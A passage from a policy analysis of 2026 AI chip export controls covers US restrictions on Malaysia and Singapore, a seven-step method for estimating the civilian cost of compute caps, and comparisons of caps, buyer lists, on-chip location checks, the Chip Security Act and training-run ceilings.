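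A country cannot appeal against its place on the list, although a company that is refused a licence can appeal to the Commerce Department. Foreign governments, like anyone else, can comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force. China complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the 2022 chip controls, but the United States holds that the WTO cannot review US judgements about national security, and the WTO's appeal body has had too few members to hear cases since 2019. In practice, Malaysia and Singapore have to bargain with Washington directly, and smaller or poorer countries have less to bargain with.

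The usual reply to Kumar is that chips were reaching China through these hubs. When the bureau published the rule, John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed it as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). There is good evidence that Chinese companies rented American chips in Southeast Asia, where it was legal. Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their users, and Nvidia allowed its cloud partners to get up to 49% of their business from Chinese customers. If the controls on sales to China are worth having, it makes little sense to let Chinese companies rent thousands of the same chips abroad.

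The case for licences on every advanced chip going to the five countries is weaker because it depends on how much smuggling took place, which is still under investigation. The Malaysian prime minister said on 13 November that there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of the country, although his trade ministry was still checking customs records. The rental limit already applies to Chinese customers in every country. The import licences add a check on smuggling, but they also burden local buyers who have no Chinese customers.

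According to Garekar, Singapore's home affairs ministry said it had repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI to help with its investigations and had received little assistance. If that is right, closer US cooperation with Singapore's investigators might have stopped some of the diversion without making honest buyers in five countries apply for licences.

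## Estimating the civilian cost of a compute restriction, before and after it starts

Officials who draft a limit like the one on Malaysia need to know roughly how much it will harm civilians, but there is no standard method for estimating this for chips. A witness told Canada's parliament that even for sanctions in general, the tools for assessing impact "are not very well developed yet" (openparliament.ca).

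Two older guides together cover most of the civilian costs. An appendix to the Office of Technology Assessment's 1994 study covers what export controls cost exporters. The *Sanctions Assessment Handbook* (Bessler, Garfield and Mc Hugh, 2004), written for the UN's humanitarian office, gives a method for assessing the effects on people in the restricted country. The assessor defines the measure and the outcome, records conditions beforehand, traces the links between the two, gathers data on each link, and only then separates the effect of the sanctions from other causes. Later guidance from IASC, a forum of UN and other aid agencies, covers the effects on aid operations but not the wider social and economic effects.

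For chips, an assessor can combine the two guides into seven steps:

1. State the security aim of the restriction.
2. Fix the counterfactual, meaning how many chips the country would have bought without it.
3. Estimate the civilian share of the chips that buyers lose.
4. Value the lost use against the next-best alternative.
5. Add the cost of waiting for licences.
6. Add any slower growth that the earlier steps miss.
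7. Give a range, and name the assumption that moves it most.

An invented country shows the arithmetic. It wants 20,000 accelerators, and an American cap limits it to 8,000.

### The aim and the counterfactual

A UN expert group on sanctions, whose paper Global Policy Forum reproduces, thought that any assessment should take account of the sanctions' political purpose. In the invented country, whether the cap's civilian cost is worth estimating depends on that purpose. Suppose the army wants 2,000 of the 20,000 chips. A cap of 8,000 will not keep chips from the army, because the government can give the army its 2,000 first and leave the other 6,000 to civilians. The same cap could stop anyone in the country from training a very large model on 15,000 chips. Recording the purpose only as "national security" would not distinguish between these two aims.

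The counterfactual is harder to estimate, because the figure of 20,000 is what buyers ask for, which may be more than they need. An assessor can check it against the money and electricity available. At $25,000 a chip, 20,000 accelerators would cost $500 million, and at 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, they would draw 28 megawatts. If the country's data centres had room for only 14,000, the cap would deny it 6,000 chips instead of 12,000, halving the estimated loss. The counterfactual also depends on other governments' decisions, such as Beijing's refusal in 2026 to let in most of the H200s that Washington had licensed.

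Estimates of what Cold War controls cost the United States depend heavily on the method used. American officials refused licences for about $0.8 billion of exports in 1992. The economist J. David Richardson, whose work the Office of Technology Assessment describes, estimated that national security controls on trade with Communist countries had cost between $4.5 billion and $20 billion of exports in 1989. He predicted US exports to each country from its income, population and distance, and treated the shortfall in actual exports as the effect of controls. This method includes sales that nobody applied to make, which licence records miss, but it also attributes to the controls anything else that depressed trade, such as the buyer's own politics.

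### The civilian share and the next-best alternative

The cap denies the invented country 12,000 chips. If civilians would have used 90% of them, a civilian share of 0.9, they lose 10,800. For a real country, evidence of the share would come from order books and cloud companies' records of who runs what. The use a buyer declares on a licence application is weaker evidence, because buyers know which uses get approved.

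The next step is to put a yearly net value on each chip, meaning what its users gain from it in a year after paying for the chip, its electricity and the staff who run it. The loss is the difference between that value and the net value of whatever they use instead:

$$\text{yearly loss} = D \times s \times (v - a)$$

The yearly civilian loss is *D* × *s* × (*v* − *a*), where *D* is the number of chips denied, *s* is the civilian share, *v* is the yearly net value of a controlled chip and *a* is that of the alternative. Suppose 10,800 of the denied chips would have gone to civilians, and a controlled chip is worth $12,000 a year and an older one $7,000. Civilians then lose 10,800 × $5,000, or $54 million a year. With no alternative, they lose 10,800 × $12,000, or $129.6 million a year. If the older chip is worth as much as the controlled one, they lose nothing.

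The formula assumes that the army gives up chips in proportion to its use. If the government supplies the army first, civilians bear the whole shortage of 12,000 chips and the loss rises to $60 million. The increase is small because the army uses few of the chips, but it would be large in a country where the army used half.

### What recent estimates say AI use is worth

The figures of $12,000 and $7,000 are the weakest part of the calculation, and a real assessor would have to estimate them. Rental prices are a starting point. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) takes that price from actual deals in mid-October. A customer who rented an H100 at that rate all year would pay about $24,000. The net value is what the customer gains beyond that payment.

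The best recent estimate of that gain covers people who use chatbots. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum of money. Each person got one offer, between $1 and $500. The researchers drew a demand curve from the share who refused at each price, and the area under it gave an average value of $124.50 a month. Multiplying by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* put the total at $183 billion, up from $116 billion a year earlier.

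The answers are hypothetical, since nobody had to give up anything, and they come from people who take online surveys. But the total may be too low, because 12% of users refused even $500 and the method counts no value above that. The median user wanted only about $11. Most of the value therefore goes to a minority of heavy users, and the harm from a restriction depends on whether those users lose access.

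The $172 billion estimate comes from a survey about losing AI altogether, whereas a cap on chips usually makes AI slower or more expensive. An assessor should therefore not divide that figure by the number of chips in America to get a value per chip. A better survey for the invented country would ask users how much they would have to be paid to use last year's model for a month, or to wait an hour for answers.

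For businesses and public services, another approach is to estimate the dollar value of the work a chip does. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) ran one open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, on different accelerators and valued the completed tasks using weights taken from GDP. Nvidia's B200 produced $536 of output per megajoule of energy, the H100 $402 and AMD's MI350X $124. A buyer limited to H100s instead of B200s would therefore get about a quarter less output from the same electricity, and one limited to MI350Xs would get more than three-quarters less. The margins of error for the two Nvidia chips overlap. Output per unit of energy matters most where power is scarce, and elsewhere an assessor would want output per chip.

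The same experiment shows why average output per chip can be misleading. On the same tasks, one H100 produced $64.79 of output and cost $0.71 to run, while eight produced $67.81 and cost $4.12, so the seven extra chips added less than they cost. A larger model might need all eight, so this will not hold for every use, but the chips a country loses to a cap may well be the ones it would have used least profitably. If buyers can resell or rent chips to one another, the least valuable uses stop first and the average overstates the loss. If officials decide who gets the chips, a valuable use can stop while a trivial one continues.

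Figures for AI's share of GDP are the easiest to find but the least useful for estimating civilian costs. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) calculates that the technology sector added 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points to American growth in two successive quarters. These figures measure production, so a new data centre counts even if its customers gain little, and a free chatbot that saves a student hours hardly counts.

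In the model in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), consumers always gain when computing gets cheaper, so a restriction that makes it more expensive should leave them worse off, though theory does not establish by how much.

### Delay, growth and the range

Suppose the 8,000 permitted chips also need licences, which take six months. Civilians would use 7,200 of these chips and would rely on older ones while they wait. At $5,000 per chip per year, the wait would cost them 7,200 × $5,000 × 0.5, or $18 million. It would cost $43.2 million if they had no alternative. The wait happens only once, so the civilian loss in the central case is $72 million in the first year and $54 million in each later year.

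A six-month wait for a licence would be unusually long. American licences took 31 days on average in 1993, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. But at the rate of improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate for Nvidia's data-centre chips, the fastest one on sale after six months would be about 27% faster than the fastest one today, so a buyer whose order arrives late falls further behind competitors elsewhere.

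Slower growth is the most speculative item. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's deliberately conservative estimate that AI will raise productivity by less than 0.66% over ten years. If the invented country produces $50 billion a year, a 0.66% gain is worth $330 million a year by the tenth year. The cap costs civilians a quarter of the value they would have had from their chips ($54 million out of $216 million). If productivity gains shrink by the same quarter, the country forgoes $82.5 million a year by then. That figure already includes the $54 million direct loss, so slower growth adds only $28.5 million.

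Acemoglu's figure looks too low. In March 2026, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that revised American data were showing signs of a gain from AI. If the gain were three times as large and the direct loss stayed the same, the extra loss from slower growth would be about $194 million a year by the tenth year, more than everything else in the calculation. The extra loss could also be close to zero, because people in the country can still use AI that runs on chips abroad. An assessor should therefore report the loss from slower growth separately from the other costs.

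The table leaves growth out and shows how the other figures move.

| Assumption | Loss each year | One-off cost of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Older chips are as good | $0 | $0 |
| Older chips are worth $7,000 a year | $54 million | $18 million |
| The same, but the army gets its chips first | $60 million | $15 million |
| Only half the civilian buyers can get older chips | $91.8 million | $30.6 million |
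| Nobody can get an alternative | $129.6 million | $43.2 million |

Raising the civilian share from 0.8 to 1 increases the estimated yearly loss from $48 million to $60 million, but changing the assumed alternative to the restricted chips can move it from zero to $129.6 million. An assessor with a month for the work should therefore spend most of it finding out which older chips are on sale, at what price, and whether local engineers can use them.

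The range also changes over time, so an estimate from the first year is out of date by the second. If the country's demand grew to 30,000 chips and the cap stayed at 8,000, the yearly loss would rise to $99 million. Better alternatives would reduce the loss.

### What to record before the start

Once a restriction is in force, it is too late to measure the conditions that preceded it. Bessler and colleagues advise recording recent trends as well as current conditions, because with a single snapshot, something that was already getting worse will look like damage from the sanctions. For chips, two years of monthly figures would be reasonable, ending before the first press leaks, since buyers stock up when they hear that a rule is coming.

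Their handbook separates process indicators, such as the number of children in treatment, from outcome indicators, such as the share who are malnourished. Process indicators are quicker to collect and change sooner. In the first year of a chip restriction, almost everything measurable will be a process indicator, and death rates would not help.

| Indicator | What to record | How it can mislead |
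|---|---|---|
| Rental price | Dollars per chip-hour, by chip model and country | Advertised prices differ from prices paid |
| Chip purchases | Price and number delivered, by model | A licence does not prove a delivery |
| Licences | Days to a decision, plus withdrawn and abandoned orders | Buyers who never apply leave no trace |
| Research | Computing hours that laboratories request and receive, and queueing time | Counts of papers lag, and researchers switch topics |
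| Hospitals | Scans that staff read with AI help, and days to a result | Use was probably growing anyway |
| Other public services | Hours of AI use, spending, and projects on hold | Budgets change for other reasons |

The assessor has to use the same measure of each quantity before and after the restriction. EconoTimes reported that in mid-October 2026 an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Over a year the difference is about $6,900 per chip, more than the $5,000 on which the estimate for the invented country is based. An assessor who used transaction prices before the restriction and advertised rates after it would find a large effect even if neither had changed.

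Licence records are less precise than they look. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the Commerce Department's database counted applications, and one application could cover several kinds of goods. Many licences reflected forecasts of two years' sales, and the department did not know whether the goods had ever shipped. Its control numbers also did not match the codes in trade statistics, so nobody could work out what share of an industry's exports needed a licence. Recording the model, number of units, type of buyer, shipment date and matching customs code for every chip licence would fix these problems.

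### Separating the rule from other shocks

The 2026 rental market shows how badly a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. In the spring, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rental prices had risen 40%, and attributed the increase to soaring demand for AI services, not to any export rule. The American rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, and late that month The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Comparing October prices with December prices would therefore make the rule appear to have lowered them.

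Comparing the restricted country with similar unrestricted countries separates the restriction's effect from shocks that hit them all. Suppose the price of an hour on an H100 starts at $2.80 in the restricted country and its neighbours, then rises to $3.60 in the restricted country and $3.30 in the neighbours. The wider market accounts for 50 cents of the rise, and the restriction probably for the other 30. But the restriction can also change the neighbours' prices. Chips that the restricted country cannot buy may go to the neighbours and push prices down there, which makes the restriction look more harmful than it is. If customers from the restricted country rent from the neighbours instead, prices there go up and the restriction looks less harmful than it is. Using several comparison countries, some of them far away, helps to detect these errors.

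Assessors could also compare prices with traders' forecasts. CME Group (2026), which runs American futures exchanges, announced contracts on the monthly rental of an H100 and a B200, to start in October. According to The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October*, they would yield a public curve of expected prices for the coming year. An assessor could save the curve from the day before a restriction is announced and see how far prices later departed from it. The curve can serve as a check on the comparison between countries but cannot replace it, because the contracts do not track prices in any one restricted country and traders may have guessed that a rule was coming.

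For effects other than prices, the UN handbook's method is to trace the chain of causes one link at a time. For example, a cloud company gets fewer chips, it raises its prices, and a hospital then drops the software that reads its scans. At each link, the assessor estimates how much the restriction contributed and states their confidence in that estimate. If they are 90% confident in the first link, 70% in the second and 50% in the third, and the uncertainties are independent, their confidence in the whole chain is about 32%. Interviews help, since a hospital manager knows whether the hospital dropped the software because of its price or because the doctors disliked it.

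Bessler and colleagues describe cases where almost everyone blamed the wrong cause. Infant mortality in Yugoslavia had fallen faster than in any neighbouring country, but health officials there in the 1990s were convinced that sanctions had doubled it. In Serbia, people blamed sanctions for shortages of medicine. Sanctions had delayed some contracts, but UN oversight had also guaranteed that suppliers would get paid. When that oversight ended, many suppliers stopped trading with the health ministry and the shortages got worse. In Liberia in 2001, cuts in aid had already cost more than the sanctions would.

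### Who should collect the data

Every party with good data on a chip control also has an interest in how much harm to civilians an estimate finds. The American licensing agency knows how long its reviews take but also has to defend them. Exporters know which sales they lost, but the Office of Technology Assessment warned that analysts would have to correct for bias in exporters' accounts. The restricted country's government runs the hospitals, and the false figures for Iraqi child deaths came from a survey that Iraq's government had staffed.

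One workable arrangement would be for the organisations that hold the records to collect the data and for a separate group to analyse it, such as university researchers who publish their measures and comparison countries before the rule starts. Licensing officials would release figures by chip model and type of buyer, without company names. University computing centres and hospital associations would report their own use, and the analysts would check a sample in person. For prices, Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* page advertises a dataset of rental prices by country, and SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly index that combines market quotes with surveys of contracts. A trading firm backs Silicon Data, which is a reason to use both sources.

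The Office of Technology Assessment wanted the US government to collect and publish better figures on the costs of its controls, but it was mostly concerned with costs to American companies. Foreign patients and students cannot vote in US elections, so an international body or a charity will probably have to fund estimates of the harm to them.

### How estimates go wrong

The most common error is to treat lost sales as lost welfare. The 12,000 chips that the invented country cannot buy would have cost $300 million, over five times the central estimate of civilian harm. But the buyers still have the $300 million, and if demand is strong, the manufacturer sells the chips to somebody else. Of that sum, only profit that the manufacturer cannot replace is a loss. A 1987 study by the National Academies put the yearly cost of controls to American exporters at $9.3 billion, according to *Export Controls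 Industrial Policy in Reverse*. The study's count included lost sales, lost profits and lost jobs, which overlap, but no losses to foreign buyers.

Revenue can also understate the harm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their estimate of a $172 billion benefit to American users with about $14 billion of consumer revenue worldwide. If a restriction cut off a free chatbot, its users would lose a useful service but revenue would barely fall.

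Ignoring substitutes more than doubles the estimate for the invented country, from $54 million to $129.6 million. An assessor can also overestimate how much substitutes help. If a rule covers thirty countries, all of them will look for the same older chips at once, and the price will rise. If this reduced the yearly net value of an older chip from $7,000 to $5,000, the loss would rise from $54 million to $75.6 million. Thirty assessors working separately with today's prices would all miss this increase.

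Unrepresentative samples also cause errors. The UN handbook describes how an analyst counted 2,000 deaths in one day in a famine zone in Biafra, and others multiplied the figure by 365 to get an annual total. The equivalent for chips would be to apply the rental price from the worst week after a rule to the whole year. Companies that answer a call for evidence are also a biased sample, because those with no complaint seldom respond.

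Finally, an estimate can leave out the civilians whom the restriction protects, as the World Bank's model of the Palestinian economy did. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that an estimate should include the costs of having no control, and that the hard part is judging how likely the feared event would be with and without the control. An assessor who can't estimate that can instead calculate how much the restriction would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost. Suppose officials fear an attack that would do $10 billion of harm to civilians. To justify its cost of $54 million a year, the cap would have to lower the probability of the attack by 0.54 percentage points each year. If there were no alternative chips, the cost would be higher and the cap would have to lower the probability by 1.3 points.

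The cap could still be unfair, because the people it protects may live in a different country from the patients and students it harms. A single net figure would hide this. The Office of Technology Assessment thought it was probably impossible to quantify how much controls delay weapons programmes, so officials who defend the cap will need other evidence for the 0.54 points.

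## Choosing what to restrict: chips, quantities, users or uses

To judge whether the invented country's cap is worth $54 million a year, officials also need to know whether another restriction would give the same protection for less. They could restrict chips above a performance threshold, cap each country's purchases, bar named buyers, restrict how buyers use chips or who can rent them, control the machines that make chips, or require chips to have location verification. Most real regimes combine several of these.

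| Design | Who pays most | What it misses | What enforcement needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance threshold | Anyone in the restricted country who needs a fast chip | Large numbers of slower chips | Test results for each model, and regular updates |
| Country cap | Civilians, if the army or smugglers get chips first | Who receives the permitted chips | A running count of shipments |
| Barred buyers | Listed organisations, and unlisted ones that suppliers drop | Front companies and resale | Research into who owns each buyer |
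| End use or remote access | Cloud companies and their customers | Customers who lie or split their work | Records from data centres |
| Chipmaking machines | Machine makers, and buyers of any chip from the affected factories | Imported chips and machines already installed | Agreement among the few countries that export them |
| Location check | Chip buyers, in money and privacy | Misuse by a chip's lawful owner | Staff to follow up when a chip doesn't answer |

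### Restricting chips or quantities

A performance threshold is the easiest design to enforce at the border, because a customs officer can look up a model number. But it protects civilians only if the best chip below it suits them nearly as well, and that chip may also suit an army nearly as well. A threshold therefore makes most sense when the dangerous use needs speed that most civilian uses don't, as with training the largest models. CoCom's computer limits partly support this. They worked while fast computers were rare, but ordinary machines later exceeded them.

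Officials can easily count chips against a country cap, but the count doesn't show who uses them. The United States never enforced its own caps, so the evidence comes from shortages under sanctions, when governments protected their armies and let civilians absorb the loss. A cap makes sense if the aim is to limit a country's total computing power, but it is a poor way to keep a few thousand chips from the country's army.

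### Restricting buyers or uses

A list of barred buyers leaves everyone else free to trade, at least in law. Iraq in the 1980s is a strong case for such lists, since officials could have spotted the worst purchases from the applicants' names. But about a third of the names on the American lists of Chinese organisations were universities and other institutions, and suppliers also dropped unlisted customers. A listed buyer can quickly set up a new company, so enforcement depends on ownership research that small exporters can't afford.

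Enforcing rules on end use or remote access depends on what happens after the sale. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that American export controls rely on officials being able to check who uses a chip, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted companies from renting equivalent computing power. The controls do not provide these abilities. Data centres can supply some of them, because they already record chip-hours, chip types and electricity use for billing. Ansari also cites software that used such signals to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model.

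That accuracy was measured in cooperating data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their work. Such customers could also split a job among several cloud companies, so that no single company would see the total. The software could cause trouble for honest customers too. Suppose 100 of a cloud company's 10,000 jobs are AI training and the software classifies both kinds of job correctly 95% of the time. It would flag 95 of the training jobs and 495 of the others, so about five in six flagged jobs would not be AI training. A weather service, for example, might have to explain its work every month.

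Past cases support monitoring where the supplier has access, as with the Cray in New Delhi, but not where it has none, as in Iraq while UN inspectors were away.

Chatham House recommends combining limits on training compute with identity checks on cloud customers and limits on what people can ask a model to do, and at what scale. It argues that evading all three is much harder than evading one or two. That is plausible, but honest customers also have to satisfy all three, so the civilian costs add up.

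### Restricting the machines that make chips

Chipmaking equipment, like the early supercomputers that CoCom restricted, is hard to smuggle because the machines are huge, few companies make them, and buyers need the maker's help to keep them running. The low share of usable chips from SMIC's Ascend line suggests that the equipment controls on China have had an effect. These controls take longer than a chip ban to harm civilians, but the harm may spread further, because a factory that lacks machines makes fewer phone processors as well as fewer accelerators.

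The main weakness of controls on chipmaking machines is that the United States does not make all of them, as ASML's sales to China showed. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) bill would tighten these controls. Its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), credits the lead in this equipment to the United States and its allies together. When Congress moved to put this bill and two others on chips into the annual defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Beijing had already cut off metals in response to earlier controls, so an assessor should count retaliation among the likely costs.

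Equipment controls also take years to work and do not restrict imported chips. The invented country has no chip factory, so these controls would not keep any chips from it.

### What each withheld chip costs

Suppose the invented country's own army no longer wants chips, but smugglers would send 10% of the 20,000 it imports each year, or 2,000, to a country under an arms embargo. The civilian share is still 90%, so the cap of 8,000 still costs civilians $54 million a year. If smuggling falls in proportion to imports, 800 chips a year still reach the embargoed country. The cap therefore keeps 1,200 chips a year from that country at a civilian cost of $45,000 each, nearly twice what a chip sells for.

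Suppose officials drop the cap and require every chip to confirm its location. This costs $10 million a year, or $500 a chip, and stops 1,600 of the 2,000. The cost per withheld chip is $6,250, about a seventh of what it was under the cap.

| Restriction | Chips withheld each year | Civilian cost | Cost per chip withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, smuggling falls in proportion | 1,200 | $54 million | $45,000 |
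| Cap, smugglers get their chips first | 0 | $60 million | None withheld |
| Location check stops 80% | 1,600 | $10 million | $6,250 |
| Location check stops 40% | 800 | $10 million | $12,500 |
| Location check stops 5% | 100 | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Cap, plus a check that stops 80% | 1,840 | $58 million | About $31,500 |

The ranking depends on how hard the check is to defeat. If the check stops fewer than about 222 chips ($10 million divided by $45,000), or 11% of the smuggling, the cap costs less per chip. The ranking also depends on smuggling falling in proportion. Buyers under an embargo usually pay more, so smugglers may outbid local hospitals for the 8,000 permitted chips. In that case the cap withholds nothing and civilians lose $60 million.

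A low cost per chip stopped can also hide weaker protection. A check that stops 40% costs much less per chip than the cap but lets 400 more chips through. Stopping those 400 by using the cap instead would cost another $44 million, or $110,000 each. Adding a cap to a check that works well costs even more per chip, at $200,000 for each of the last 240 stopped. Whether that is worth paying depends on what the embargoed army would do with the chips.

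Suppose that army needs 2,000 chips for a project. It would get them in one year without controls, in two and a half years under the cap, and in five years with a check that stops 80%. A government that can use the delay, for instance to develop a defence, gains more from the check. But if the army needs only 200 chips, it gets them within about six months under either design. Neither design then helps much, and officials would do better to watch likely buyers.

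The country and the $10 million figure are both hypothetical. If manufacturers add the $10 million to their prices and the elasticities match those in the earlier server example, buyers pay 80% of it, which adds $400 to the price of a $25,000 chip.

### How a chip can confirm its location

The check relies on the fact that nothing travels faster than light. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes the method. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key unique to it. The server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds means that the chip is no further away than

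$$d = \frac{200 \times t}{2} \text{ km}$$

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 km of that server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip look farther away, but cannot make it look closer without stealing the chip's key.

The method can distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China, but it can't distinguish between two towns on either side of a border. Slow networks make chips look farther away than they are, so a university with a poor connection could fail the check even if its chips are where they should be. The check also can't detect a lawful owner who runs an army's work on a chip that never moves, so it would not have helped in the earlier version of the invented country, where the army was a local customer.

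People disagree less about whether the method is ready than the public argument suggests. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods*, manufacturers could add it with a firmware update, which changes the chip's built-in software.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judged the method highly feasible but imprecise, and estimated that it would take two to four years. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the check, says working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100.

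In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Nvidia's staff privately told Congressman Bill Foster that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster, who sponsors the bill that would require tracking, has nothing in writing, but independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was largely available.

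The harder problem is that a smuggler may try to defeat the check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* warns that the H100's protection against reinstalling older firmware is probably too weak. A smuggler could therefore remove the check, and the chip would stop reporting. Officials would know that it was missing, but it would go on working. They could refuse to sell the buyer more chips, which would deter a cloud company that wants next year's chips but not a front company that planned to buy once and disappear. The smuggler could also claim that the chip had broken. So the 80% in the example is plausible for buyers with a reputation to lose but too high for criminals.

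Ansari suggests judging such devices by the standard that nuclear inspectors use, which is whether they reveal tampering, not whether they make it impossible.

### The Chip Security Act

Foster and Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. By 9 December 2026 the House had included it in its final version of the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026), so all three are likely to become law.

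The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June version of the act, gives the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. The department can choose among these options, and can vary them by region and buyer:

- Auditors periodically count the chips at the buyer's site.
- An American company, or another that the department considers reliable, certifies that it still controls all of them.
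- The chips answer a landmark server.

The Chip Security Act covers only chips for AI data centres, which spares gamers, and it doesn't require changes to hardware. Audits suit hospitals and laboratories that keep their servers offline, but they are easier to fool than checks that require a chip to sign a message with its own key, which a dummy server can't do. Prosecutors have accused smugglers of setting up dummy servers in a warehouse and using hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill asks for "periodic" inspections without making them random, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the point is sound, and the Commerce Department could require random inspections in its regulations.

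In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the department to need ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million over 2026–31. This low estimate leaves out what exporters would spend to meet new licence conditions, because the law on such estimates does not count that spending as a mandate. It also leaves out foreign buyers' losses, although the office expects officials to refuse more licences.

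Buyers worry more about trust than about price. Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over claims that it could track its chips and disable them remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any kill switch and called proposals for one a gift to hackers, according to 3DTested. The fear is reasonable, because a weakness built into everyone's product can outlive the policy behind it, as happened with export-grade encryption.

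The June text states that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, but this does not forbid the department from requiring one. The text would also let the department keep a record of the location and current user of every exported AI chip. A Brazilian hospital with its own servers would then appear in a foreign government's register. The text does direct the department to adapt its rules to other countries' privacy laws and to prioritize reducing cybersecurity risks in any later, stronger mechanism.

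Letting operators certify their own chips favours American cloud companies, as the November 2026 rule does, and leaves most local operators with audits or pings. But the text also includes a request that the department consider looser export controls for countries whose chips carry the mechanism. Most Malaysian buyers would probably be better off with a location check instead of an import licence, but if they faced both, civilians would bear both burdens.

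### Ceilings on training runs

Other proposed limits on compute are meant to stop every country, including those that adopt them, from training models that might escape human control or help people build weapons of mass destruction. Ansari describes several. One, by Ramiah and colleagues, is a "Global Compute Pause Button" that would cap the number of operations chips could do, with licences and a chip registry to enforce it. Another, by Belfield, is a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

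Their thresholds count the total operations in a training run, not the speed of a chip, so small users can own the best chips and stay far below the limit. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of this kind, 10^25 operations, to decide which developers must assess and report risks, though it doesn't ban larger runs. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If a hospital ran eight of them all year at 40% of that speed, it would reach about 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the EU's threshold. Under the same assumptions, training DeepSeek's V3 took about 4 × 10^24.

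A cap on the number of chips is a poor way to do this. At 40% of full speed, the hypothetical country could reach 10^25 operations in about 15 days with 20,000 H100s, or about 37 days with the 8,000 the cap allows. The cap would take chips from hospitals but delay the dangerous run by only three weeks.

The level of the ceiling determines whom it affects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. That is a quarter of what V3 needed, so the ban would stop medium-sized developers as well as the largest. The draft would also require monitoring of clusters of more than 16 H100s. A hospital with three eight-chip servers would therefore be monitored, even though it could not come near the ceiling.

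Everyone else, including people in countries with no AI industry, would lose out later by going without the models that developers would have trained. By Acemoglu's estimate, the invented country would gain $330 million a year from AI by the tenth year. If that gain builds up evenly, a one-year delay would cost the country $33 million in each year of the decade. A ceiling would delay only part of the gain, because people could go on using existing models and finding new uses for them.

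Critics care most about medicine. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in 2023 that any slowing of AI would cost lives, and compared deaths that AI could have prevented to murder. The argument is serious, because if a disease kills 100,000 people a year and a ceiling on compute delays its cure by two years, 200,000 people die who might have lived.

But the argument depends on the cure needing a model above the ceiling, and some of the most useful medical AI has needed very little compute. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with less than a thousandth of 10^25 operations. General-purpose models may prove better at finding cures than specialised ones, which would strengthen the critics' case. Supporters of a ceiling also base their case on saving lives, by preventing deaths from an uncontrolled AI or an engineered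 pandemic. The two sides disagree mostly about how likely those disasters are and how long a ceiling would last.

The ceiling may also have to fall over time. Ansari lists better algorithms among the main threats to compute limits, because they let developers get the same ability from fewer operations. While export thresholds have to rise as ordinary chips improve in order to spare civilians, a safety ceiling would have to be lowered to keep preventing the same danger, and would apply to smaller and smaller laboratories.

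Countries also can't yet verify one another's compliance well. Ansari finds that governments with compute rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. On-chip meters that count operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and perhaps four more years to spread. Until then, inspectors could look for sites that use a lot of electricity, but power use alone does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, so some of the first sites they visited would probably be weather centres. Nobody has published how often this method would misidentify sites.

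## Writing exemptions, licensing procedures and reviews that work

Almost any sanction or export control will affect hospitals, universities and small companies, although they are rarely the target. Officials can exempt these buyers, grant them licences quickly, or loosen the rule later. Sanctions have included exemptions for decades, but many worked much worse in practice than on paper.

### Iran: medicines that were legal to sell

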